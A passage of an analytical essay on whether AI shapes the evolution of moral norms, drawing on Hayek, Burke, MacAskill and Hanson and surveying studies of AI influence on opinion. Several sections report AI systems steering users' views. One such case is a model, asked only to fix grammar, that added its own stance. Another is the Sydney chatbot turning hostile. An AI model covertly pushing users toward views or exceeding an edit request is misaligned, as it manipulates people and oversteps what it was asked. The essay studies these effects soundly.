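
A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and had three models revise them in line with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in many different directions. All three models made larger changes that pushed the essays in much the same direction, toward support for the cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them, and a model told to fix only the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently". All three were small, inexpensive models, and the best current ones may follow such instructions more closely.

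Abdulhai and colleagues also studied how scientists judge one another's work, which comes closer to a norm. A detection program classified 21 percent of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the organizers had banned such reviews. The researchers found that AI reviews gave the same papers scores about a point higher, on average, than human reviews did. The AI reviews also put less weight on a paper's clarity and importance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work and apply it at scale. If such reviews become common, a field's idea of good research could shift without anyone having proposed the change, and the shift would not mean that anyone had learned something new about what makes research good.

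Two experiments reached different results on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, a large experiment from 2024, participants thought up new uses for an object after seeing other people's ideas, with AI ideas mixed in for some of them. Exposure to AI ideas made the participants' ideas more diverse as a group but did not change their average creativity. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. The results may differ because participants in the first experiment saw a few AI ideas among many human ones, while those in the second all used the same source.

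Small effects could matter because so many people use the same few assistants. Abdulhai and colleagues cite 2025 figures that put weekly users of language models at over a billion. An experiment that lasts one session cannot show whether the effects would add up over years of use or people would learn to ignore the suggestions.

### Opinions that come back as evidence

Developers train new models partly on what users write and prefer, and earlier models have already influenced both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop. In its model, *N* people estimate the same quantity. Each gathers some evidence and also consults the same AI, which learns from everyone's opinions. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight *a*, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight *b*, where 1 means as much trust as in their own view.

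Each time people's opinions pass through the model and return to them, the influence of those opinions is multiplied by *N* × *a* × *b*. People mistake what comes back for independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said before. If *N* × *a* × *b* is below 1, this influence shrinks with each pass, and new evidence leads the group to the truth. If it is above 1, the influence grows until it outweighs new evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and *a* at 0.02, the product is 0.8 when *b* is 0.4, so the group finds the truth. When *b* is 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the group goes wrong.

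This is the informational cascade from Sunstein's assisted suicide example, with a model that repeats everyone's opinion back to them. If the model simply averages its users' opinions, so that their weights add up to 1, even a group of a billion users goes wrong only when *b* is above 1, meaning that people trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and a model's independent sources of knowledge counteract the loop.

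One simulation of the loop used 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each of which started with an opinion from an internet debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarized the group's own views. On one topic, the copies started in two camps and nearly all agreed after 200 rounds, though real people would probably change their minds less easily.

Qiu and colleagues therefore also examined real chats with OpenAI's models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the company released new versions, and stayed lower. In some cases, though, variety rose over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the technology. The drops are consistent with a feedback loop but do not prove one, because a new version may also attract different users.

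### Persuasion and steering

Learners who copy successful people can see how those people's lives are going. A chatbot has no harvest, marriage or children to judge its advice by, so people have to rely on other signs that it is trustworthy.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people across two experiments wrote about social questions with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. In a survey straight afterwards, the attitudes of those who had used the assistant had moved toward its position. The questions included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers in the experiment with Indian and American writers, told the magazine that few people realize chatbots are pushing them toward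 a view.

People who suspect a bias can discount it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the view that most economists hold. The researchers first warned some of them that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing political party, and the warning made it less persuasive. Such distrust protects people from manipulation only when they notice the bias, and here it also made them less willing to accept a view that most experts share.

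Companies can also adjust every copy of an assistant at once. *Playing with the dials of belief* imagines a company making its assistant more soothing in political conversations. The change might play down some communities' anger about policing, because the training data had treated that anger as abusive, but not anger about taxes. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice. People would then hear fewer complaints from those a norm harms, and a community needs to hear those complaints to correct the norm. This scenario is a projection, and nobody has measured such an effect.

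In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) draws on Hayek to argue against AI assistants that steer their users. He begins with nudges, ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to choose what the designer thinks best, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein has defended nudges as unavoidable, because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that an arrangement that grew out of many people's decisions differs from one that a planner designed to produce a certain result. He thinks markets and science deserve special respect because they keep correcting themselves. Automatic enrollment may suit most employees today, but it also gives them less practice in planning for old age, a skill they may need if conditions change.

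Koralus thinks AI could extend such steering to almost any decision. An assistant with a fixed picture of what works will hide options that do not fit it, so people never learn how those options would have turned out. If it steers each person differently, people have no shared experience to complain about. People also discover what they value partly by making decisions, and an assistant that makes the decisions easy may shape those values too.

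An inherited norm is a kind of default, and it saves people from thinking. But a village changes its defaults one household at a time, and neighbors can watch what happens. A company can change a default for millions of people overnight, leaving nobody under the old one for comparison.

As a remedy, Koralus proposes assistants that work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions but lets them reach their own conclusions. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for asking, in which a person would keep their judgment after considering any relevant question. He wants users to own and control their assistants, conversations to stay private, and many competing assistants to draw on questions that different communities have found important.

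Koralus has not tested this design, but the essays about money support it a little, since people who used AI for information or criticism kept their own voice. Koralus acknowledges that questions can steer people too, and competition may favor assistants that flatter their users. Burke would have had a deeper worry, that an assistant that encourages everyone to question their habits would keep learning decentralized but might weaken norms that work well for reasons nobody can state. For example, a Tukanoan woman who asked herself why she waits two more days before baking her cassava might find no good answer.

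### Conventions among language models

AI systems also increasingly interact with one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 copies of the same language model played a naming game. In each round, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had a record of its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a group. Even so, every group settled on a single letter, and groups of 200 did so about as quickly.

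The groups favored some letters over others, even when single copies had no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 model with no history picked M 50.8 percent of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. By the third round, they picked M 56 percent of the time, and the groups went on to favor M as their convention. The bias came from how the model responded to experience. A copy that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, picked M next 85 percent of the time. In the mirror-image situation, it picked Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing single copies without any history would not have revealed this bias.

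The researchers then added copies that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these copies had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group to overturn a settled convention. In similar experiments with people, about 25 percent was enough. Where the threshold is low, anyone who controls a few agents could change what all the others do.

These results concern letters of the alphabet and groups that each used a single model, with partners drawn at random. The four models are now old, and mixed groups may behave differently. But the experiment shows that spontaneous order, in Hayek's sense, can form among machines.

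A human convention can carry knowledge because people with different experiences contributed to it, or because groups that followed it fared better than others. The letter M carries neither kind of knowledge. All 24 copies had the same training, so their agreement is about as much evidence as that of 24 people who copied one neighbor. The game also rewarded only agreement, so a bad convention would have earned the same reward as a good one. This does no harm where any convention will do, as with which side of the road to drive on. It would matter if AI agents that negotiate for businesses settled on a norm for how long to make small suppliers wait for payment. Such a norm might reflect some of the human experience in the models' training data, along with quirks that nobody chose. The suppliers would bear the cost of a norm they had no part in forming.

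### Culture that depended on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that culture has served people partly because it could not survive without them. Recipes, money and ways of settling disputes spread because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful practices spread too, but a practice that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their community lost out to others. They call this a guardrail and admit that it is far from perfect. Slavery and footbinding lasted for many centuries despite it.

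If AI systems can create, pass on and choose ideas, an idea no longer needs healthy human followers to last. Ideas might then spread because AI systems process them easily. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, Llama 3.1, another company's model, would behave similarly, though the harm was small.

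They also expect AI to speed up cultural evolution. Companies already test many versions of a message to see which holds people's attention, and AI could search far more widely for whatever exploits human weaknesses. People have taken decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they may have less time to adapt to the next hazard.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process is possible but do not measure how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because if AI damaged the institutions that people rely on, it might also damage those that pay for chips and power stations, and progress could stall before people had lost control.

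Hanson, in his essay on cultural drift for Overcoming Bias, worries instead that too little selection is acting on culture. He expects AI systems as capable as people to earn Malthusian wages, which barely cover the cost of running a worker. Employers could copy any AI worker that earned more than that, and competition would push the wage back down. A group of AI systems with wasteful norms would then be unable to pay for its computers, and its norms would die out with it. But Hanson thinks this would strengthen cultural selection only if the AI systems' cultures were independent of human ones and had the variety and slower pace of change that he thinks human cultures have lost.

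Today's systems meet hardly any of these conditions. A few companies train the leading models on overlapping data and decide which behavior survives. For example, they now usually adjust their chatbots to keep anything like Sydney from reappearing.

The two accounts also conflict. Hanson makes independence from human culture a condition for AI cultures to evolve well, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that independence. If both are right, AI systems could develop norms very well adapted to their own survival, but nothing in the process would test those norms against human welfare. Anyone who wants to leave values to evolve would have to say whose survival should count.

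### Whether AI could help norms adapt

AI might also improve the conditions for undesigned change. It could add variety by making unusual ideas easier to try, as the brainstorming experiment suggests, and by helping small communities keep their own ways. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous peoples in North America have used modern technology to create more elaborate traditional art, share cultural knowledge more widely and strengthen ties between tribes. But these peoples remain marginal in the states where they live, so a culture can flourish without much influence on the wider society.

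*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull many writers toward similar ideas, while several specialized ones may expose them to a wider range. If so, some of the loss of variety comes from everyone using the same few products, and competition could reduce that loss.

AI could also help people understand other traditions. A patient assistant with knowledge of two traditions might shorten the years that MacIntyre thinks it takes to learn a rival tradition from within. In the Indian essays, the AI's suggestions instead replaced the details of Diwali with what it has in common with other holidays. But when Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o before the experiment, it offered Indian suggestions once the text had given it an Indian context. The model therefore had some of the relevant knowledge, and a better design might draw it out without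 the user having to ask. No one has tested whether this would give people the kind of understanding MacIntyre had in mind.

The third possible benefit is faster feedback. AI could conduct anonymous surveys like the one in Riyadh cheaply and often, so people would learn sooner what their neighbors really think. It could also search medical or school records for harm that no single family would notice, such as the slow poisoning from badly prepared cassava. These uses seem feasible but are mostly projections. Running simulated societies instead would be riskier, because groups of language models can have biases that human groups lack. AI cannot speed up feedback that depends on children growing up, which takes about twenty years, and by then AI itself may have changed the conditions again.

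## Could AI gather the knowledge that norms contain?

A community that cannot wait decades for feedback might instead try to collect the knowledge its norms already contain. The argument's second premise is that a convened body can use only what people can state and gather, which would rule this out. When Hayek wrote about planning in 1945, gathering knowledge meant sending forms to a statistical office. AI systems can also learn from recordings, sales data and sensors, so they may capture some knowledge that people could not put on a form.

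### Moving knowledge to the center

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how AI would affect the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Their model is of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a small chain of cafés. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so it matters who owns the cafés. A manager who owns hers can carry on alone if she falls out with headquarters, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

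Two numbers describe this trade-off. The first, λ, is the ratio of what the manager's extra effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés to what it adds when headquarters directs only hers. The second, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could realize without headquarters. A formula divides the profit according to what each person would add, averaged over the orders in which they might join the firm. It puts a weight of one-third on what the manager's effort adds to the whole firm, one-sixth on what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and one-half on what it adds when she works by herself.

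Central ownership multiplies what she adds with headquarters by λ, but it leaves her nothing to work with on her own. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If the manager could realize half the value of her effort on her own, coordination would have to make that effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to meet this condition.

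This assumes that headquarters can run a café without what the manager knows. If she cannot pass on her knowledge and the café is worthless without it, headquarters gains nothing from owning the second café when that café's manager is absent. Local ownership is then better however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. If AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

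Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can process only *K* of its *N* cafés, central ownership is sure to be better only when λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, λ must exceed about 7.6 if headquarters can process 20 of them, but only about 1.5 if it can process all of them. AI raises *K* because one system can take in far more of a firm's records at once.

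Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

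These changes happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict its effects. Chains also have other advantages, such as bargaining power with suppliers. And a chain can grow without learning what local managers knew, if customers will accept a standard cookie. A central body could likewise replace a community's norms, succeed by its own measures, and never learn what knowledge those norms contained.

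The economist Goldfarb replies in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that knowledge can also move outward. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, is at headquarters, while the local routine is already in a manual. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. Goldfarb notes that 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, and he expects wide access if several companies keep competing. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of a firm.

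Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outward, but they expect the center to gain wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. Both sides expect AI to move knowledge that used to stay in one place. If they are right, an assembly and the villages could draw on each other's knowledge, but that would not settle who should decide.

### Knowledge that comes from acting

The AI company Thinking Machines has cited Hayek to argue that productive knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived, according to a newspaper report quoted on the blog Café Hayek (DBx, 2026). The company thinks anyone who tries to collect this knowledge for a centralized intelligence will face the same difficulty as a central planner.

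A faster collector might overcome that difficulty, but Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* makes a deeper objection, that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. In 1979, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed. Even a complete record of what consumers wanted in 1978 would not have contained this demand, so no amount of computing power could have found it there.

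Even when all the facts exist, someone has to notice what they make possible. The essay retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her crying child. The toy is just marbles in a clear plastic container. She had marbles in her kitchen and could have made it for less than a dollar, but she had never thought of it.

Norms for new conditions seem to work in much the same way. No archive from 1990 could have settled whether people should answer messages from work at night, and a board that polled everyone in advance would have collected guesses. People found out by trying it, and those who did lost sleep or gained promotions. Some of them may also have come to want different things from their evenings.

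Living with the consequences of their decisions can also make people more perceptive. The essay describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while talking to a business owner about extending a loan. If she misjudges him, she may lose money, her reputation or a relationship in a town where she has to keep living. Cosmos Institute thinks she is so attentive because she has to weigh all these at once, with no single score to maximize.

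This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to calculate future norms from past records. It gives less support to the second premise, which is about the knowledge that lasting norms already contain. Tukanoan families, for example, have tried ways of preparing cassava for generations, and lived or died as a result. The Walkman example is about knowledge that nobody had yet, so it mainly supports the fourth premise, that undesigned change keeps norms up to date.

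Cosmos Institute's argument about data applies more directly to old norms. People who train a system on loan interviews must first choose what to record. They may keep the transcript and the repayment history but not the handshake or the pauses, and the system cannot learn from what they left out. Similarly, a visitor to Bali who described every temple festival but not which fields lay fallow would have left out what later researchers needed.

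Better recording may solve part of this problem. Polanyi thought that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but engineers have since built self-driving cars by training them on examples of driving. The Cosmos Institute answers that reading people is a different kind of task, because a banker interprets what she sees through years of shared life. That may be so, but the example of driving is a reason not to be confident about the limits of what AI can learn from examples.

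Cosmos Institute also puts the burden of proof on the planners, since a society that dismantles its price system cannot easily restore it. Burke would have said the same about a society's morals. This is a reason not to replace norms on a machine's advice, but a much weaker reason not to use a machine to study them.

Acemoglu (2023) agrees that markets create information as well as use it, but he is more worried about power. In his view, Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible, and five million people died. Knowing what a community's norms do for it would be as useful to a ruler who wanted to break the community as to one who wanted to help it. Acemoglu also fears that much of humanity will get its information from the same model. He thinks people who want to keep decisions decentralized may therefore have to accept more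 regulation, which Hayek's admirers have usually opposed.

### Who notices an ethical problem

Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies Hayek's ideas to organizations that make software. He argues that moral knowledge is harder to use than market knowledge because people often do not recognize it. In markets, people at least know that a shortage of tin is a problem. In a software company, for example, one developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for its deletion, while somebody else knows what the company promised those users. Neither knows that the company is breaking its promise, and no price rises to alert them.

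Hayek's usual remedy is to let the person on the spot decide. Gogoll thinks this fails here, because the developer sees an ordinary trade-off between storage and speed and has no reason to look further. Managers could ask employees to report anything with ethical implications, but only someone who already understood the implications could comply. If the developer raises the matter, colleagues may turn it into a technical question, send it to the lawyers or tell her it isn't her job.

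Gogoll uses invented numbers, not measurements from a real company, to illustrate how these losses combine. Suppose a decision raises ten ethical issues. At least one person has all the relevant facts about six of them, people recognize three of those six, and one of the three influences the decision. The gap is 1 − 1/10, so nine of the ten issues have no effect on the decision.

An AI system that could read the program, the privacy policy and the customers' complaints might connect facts that no single employee has all of, and might point out that the deletion delay is a question of honesty. It could not make managers care about the answer. A software company is a made order in Hayek's sense, with bosses and job descriptions. Villagers who live with the effects of their own customs may notice more than a developer who never meets a user. Even so, Gogoll's example weakens the assumption that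 the people on the spot can be relied on to hold moral knowledge. It also suggests that an inquiry that relied on asking people what matters would miss anything they had never thought of as a moral question.

### Language models as stores of tradition

A language model gathers a great deal of knowledge that nobody reported for that purpose. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that such models should be seen mainly as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies (quoted in Pixel Envy, *Large A.I. Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*). Shalizi (2025), one of the four researchers, calls them a new form of information retrieval.

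But a model also learns things that no writer set out to say. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls this pattern absorption. She thinks human-generated data as a whole implicitly reflects people's moral practices, and that a model can pick up the regularities without anybody listing them. She distinguishes values absorbed this way from those that developers instill on purpose.

A language model learns the word order in "a big red ball" from people's sentences, without anyone stating the rule. Letters, novels and advice columns may similarly teach a model roughly how expensive a gift has to be before it embarrasses the host, even if no writer ever named a sum. If so, the second premise is too strong, because an inquirer with enough text can pick up some tacit knowledge from what people say about other things.

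A model that has absorbed a norm in this way can describe it and perhaps apply it, as a well-brought-up child can, without knowing what the norm is for. If all the texts about cassava had been written by cooks who knew nothing of cyanide, a model could have learned each step of the recipe without learning the reason for any of them. To find the reason, it would have to combine the recipe with other knowledge, such as the chemistry of the plant.

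### What the written record leaves out

Shalizi points out that culture always passes between minds through something outside them, such as speech, a diagram or another person's actions. Much of this never becomes text. A girl learns how thoroughly to wash grated cassava by watching her mother, and neither has any reason to write it down. People tend to describe what is unusual, so the most widely shared habits may be among the least recorded.

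People also write with an audience in mind. The men in Riyadh mostly kept their support for women working outside the home to themselves, so a model trained on what they had said in public would have learned the norm and missed the private dissent. Anonymous writing reveals more, but the people who choose to post anonymously may not be typical.

Some groups write very little. Suppose that a tenth of a society's members produce nine-tenths of its text, and that everyone writes about their own habits. If 20 percent of these prolific writers follow a certain custom, compared with 80 percent of everyone else, then 74 percent of the people follow the custom, but only 26 percent of the text comes from people who follow it. A model that learned from this text would mistake the majority's custom for a minority's. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite evidence that language models are poor at learning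 facts that appear rarely in their training data, which would make the problem worse for small communities.

Historical writing has the same bias. Slaveholders left far more writing than the people they enslaved, and much of what survives about the enslaved is in their owners' records. On the many-minds view of tradition, each person's judgment counts once, but in a body of text a person counts roughly in proportion to how much they wrote and how much of it other people kept.

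Knowledge of when to bend a rule may be the hardest to recover. A nurse might let a family stay past visiting hours because the patient will probably die before morning, and leave it out of the file because noting it could get her into trouble. The written record contains the rule and perhaps a few scandals in which somebody broke it for bad reasons, but not the many sensible exceptions. A model trained on this record might learn that good nurses always enforce visiting hours.

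The record of exceptions is much better where people have to justify them in writing. Judges explain why a precedent does not apply, and religious scholars have published answers to difficult questions for centuries. Novelists often write about people who are right to break a rule. So a model may know more about when to excuse a broken contract than about when to ignore a hospital notice.

Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have in a document it calls a constitution. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company weighs "clear rules and decision procedures" against judgment that Claude can apply in context, and favors judgment. Oakeshott would probably have agreed, but he thought that people learn such judgment by working beside someone who has it, whereas a model learns largely from what such people wrote.

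In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also hopes that the makers of AI systems can help them "embody the best in humanity". The human record mixes better and worse, including sermons in defense of slavery as well as the replies to them. Someone has to choose between them, and if the developers do not, a model may favor whichever view fills more pages. A model that developers have steered toward the better parts of the record is therefore no longer a neutral store of tradition, because it also contains their judgment of what was best in that tradition.

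### An experiment on hidden functions

Asking a model why Tukanoan women wait two days before baking cassava would prove little. Henrich's explanation is well known, so it is probably in the model's training data. For an unfamiliar custom, the model might make up a plausible purpose, as Burke's thoughtful people did when they looked for latent wisdom. A good experiment would have to rule out both recalled and made-up explanations.

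Researchers could begin with 40 customs that no published work has explained, in communities that agree to take part. These might be ways of storing grain, preparing wild plants or choosing when to harvest. One team would measure what each custom does and keep the results secret. It might test the food for toxins at every stage, or compare losses on small plots where farmers do and don't follow the custom. Some customs would turn out to do nothing, and these are as necessary to the experiment as the others.

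The model would receive only what an inquirer could have collected beforehand: descriptions of each custom, the villagers' own reasons for it, and facts about the local soil, climate and wildlife. It would have to say what function, if any, the custom has, and then predict what happens if people skip a particular step or if conditions change in a specified way. Human experts would answer the same questions from the same material.

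The most important test of whether a model understands a custom is whether it can predict what happens when the custom or its circumstances change. A model that understood why people wait before baking cassava could estimate how much poison would remain after one day instead of two, and would know that a variety without the poison needs no waiting. Someone who can tell when a custom stops being useful has learned what it is for, and people need that knowledge to bend a rule safely.

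Suppose 20 of the 40 customs have a function. A model that claims to find a function in all 40 will be right 20 times without showing that it can tell which customs have one. A model that correctly explains 15 of the 20, but wrongly credits 5 of the others with a function, will be right in three quarters of its claims. That figure depends on how common useful customs are. If only one custom in ten had a function, a model with the same error rates would be right only a quarter of the time, and a community that trusted it would keep many pointless customs in the false belief that they were useful.

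A cheaper version would use invented customs. Volunteers could play a game with a hidden hazard over many rounds and pass their habits on to newcomers, as the students in Lille passed on their wheels. The researchers would know which habits protected the players, and the model could not have read about those habits. But a hazard that players can learn to avoid in an afternoon is probably much simpler than anything a village has adapted to over centuries.

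A model that did well in both versions would refute the second premise for customs whose effects researchers can measure within a few seasons. The test would not work for the norm that grown children look after their aging parents, because no team could quickly establish its effects and keep the findings hidden from the model. For such norms, researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain year, ask it to predict what followed when a country later abandoned a norm, such as a ban on divorce, and compare its predictions with what happened. Even accurate predictions would be weaker evidence than the results from the farm plots, because many other things would have changed in the country during the same years.

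## Does the argument count against convened reflection?

Suppose AI systems failed every test of that kind and the argument's first four premises were true. Lasting norms would then contain knowledge that no convened body could gather, and undesigned change would keep that knowledge up to date. Even so, whether people should avoid convened reflection would depend on what powers the convened body had.

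### Verdicts and advice

Convened reflection might end in a verdict that binds everyone. For example, a world assembly might decide, after three centuries of debate, that parents may not bring up children in any religion, and every government might enforce the decision. If religious customs had a benefit the assembly never noticed, such as giving old people regular company, everyone would lose it at once. No community would still follow the customs, so nobody could find out by comparison what had gone wrong.

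If the assembly only published its conclusions, communities could ignore them, or try them and change back. The assembly could then have good reason to propose a reform even if it knew too little to impose it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reform has a 30 percent chance of ending a wrong, which would be worth 100 points, and a 70 percent chance of destroying something useful worth 50. Imposing it would change things by (0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 50), or −5 points on average. If communities could refuse, and refused four-fifths of the harmful reforms but also, out of habit, half of the good ones, the average would be (0.3 × 50) − (0.7 × 10), or +8.

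This works only if communities can recognize harm. If they refused half of all reforms regardless of merit, the average would be −2.5, and advice would also do harm, though less. A follower of Hayek therefore has most reason to worry about advice on norms where feedback is poor, especially if a respected assembly persuaded everyone to drop the same norm at once.

People cannot leave every choice to separate communities. If one group launches spacecraft that copy themselves and settle other stars, it decides for everyone else. Ord and MacAskill proposed the long reflection largely for choices like this. If nobody convenes, whoever is ready first will choose, and the argument gives no reason to think this group would draw on more of humanity's knowledge than an assembly would.

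### A world open to many values

MacAskill also describes an arrangement in which nobody issues a verdict and people agree only on rules that allow many values to persist. In this morally exploratory world, as Vallinder summarizes it, people would put off both small and large lock-ins and try out different ways of living. Free speech would let them hear arguments for unpopular ideas, and fairly free migration would let them leave societies they disliked. International rules would keep any one country from becoming strong enough to impose its values on the rest. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* adds that MacAskill endorses charter cities, new cities with their own laws, as a way to run political experiments.

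He doubts that such a world would last on its own. Overcoming Bias quotes what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Without these, he expects the ideologies that produce the most military power to suppress the others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined that the Nazis had won the Second World War and that people today were congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that the West should not lock in its present values either.

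Hayek also wanted some deliberate design. In a 2009 debate at Cato Unbound, Caldwell quotes an early essay in which Hayek accepted that people can plan a system of general rules, so long as individuals choose what to do and how to earn a living. Hayek objected to a planner who decides each person's part. He rejected laissez-faire in those years, and much later he drafted a model constitution. Caldwell calls it "as bald an example of rationalist constructivism as ever existed", but allows that Hayek may have meant it only as a thought experiment. Delegates who met to write the rules of a morally exploratory world would be doing the same kind of work as a group.

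The two frameworks differ over which values should win. Hayek thought rules spread because the groups that followed them grew in wealth and numbers. MacAskill denies that higher fertility or faster growth makes a society morally superior. He wants values to spread mainly through reason, empathy and persuasion, so his rules would have to restrain some of the forces Hayek's theory relies on. The reviewer for Reason still thinks MacAskill's vision should appeal to supporters of limited government, partly because he can imagine a good future in which people with different ideals trade and compromise.

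His rules may also conflict with one another. He suggests that international law might stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. But if the most attractive country reached the limit, it would have to turn people away, and migration would no longer show where people wanted to live. Even without a limit, a society can look successful because it attracts migrants while, like a celibate religious order, it depends on people born elsewhere to sustain its numbers.

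### Holding change back

Robin Hanson strongly opposes the long reflection, though his account of cultural drift might seem to favor more deliberate control. In 2021 he argued that holding change back for so long would itself transform what people value. Many small choices in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided that cities should spread out around the car, yet undoing that sprawl would take generations. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government with far more control than it would need to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under it would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto ending the reflection, it might never end.

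The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection pairs Hanson with Stocker, who argued that preparing for the reflection would settle much of what people meant to reflect on. Stocker thinks countries might have to accept a global government or a single dominant power to eliminate the risk of nuclear war. Whether to accept one is the kind of question a careful civilization would want to think about first. He also expects somebody to break the agreement, because a group that thinks its rivals are about to leave for the stars has a reason to leave before them.

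If the chance that someone breaks the agreement is one in a thousand each year, the agreement has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. An even chance of lasting 10,000 years would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. So either the reflection must be much shorter or its enforcers must be very powerful, and Hanson fears such power.

Defenders of the long reflection have replied that it could allow most changes and forbid only those that nobody could ever reverse. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on spending and coordination, and that with enough of both people could undo almost anything short of extinction. He is right that there is no sharp line between reversible and irreversible changes. Still, recalling a fleet of self-copying spacecraft would be far harder than rebuilding a city. A pause that covered only the changes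 hardest to reverse would need much less policing than the one he describes, though somebody would have to decide which changes those were.

Another reply is that most human societies changed very slowly, so people could probably live with a static one. This may be true, but it partly supports Hanson, because people who adapt easily to a static world may not want to leave it.

Some defenders of the reflection think Hanson compares it with the wrong alternative. They expect that without a pause, AI will destroy humanity or unrestrained competition will produce a future with little that anyone now values. Hanson has described a society in which computer emulations of human brains do most of the work. Many readers find it repellent, but he sees a great deal to value in it and prefers it to a reflection that never ends. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides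 want different futures.

Delay may also lose very little, since 10,000 years is a tiny part of a billion, and even a slight improvement in the long-run outcome would justify the pause. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the pause turns into permanent stagnation, and stagnation would waste nearly all of the future's value, the expected loss is about a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. Supporters of a long reflection therefore need to show how people would end it, which matters much more than how long it lasts.

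In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson says that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, although he doubts that experts' deliberation has done much to change values so far. He objects instead to the central power that would protect the deliberation. He could accept an assembly that only gave advice.

Stocker also worries that people would reason worse in isolation from ordinary pressures. He gives the example of Thucydides, who wanted to write a history for all time but wrote it about a war he was living through. The reflecting society would also have interests to protect, as Aristotle's society did in slavery. Stocker asks whether philosophers would admit that conscious AI systems had mattered if their society had reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of them. A debate among ten billion people would not protect against this bias if all of them benefited from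 the same wrong.

### By whose authority

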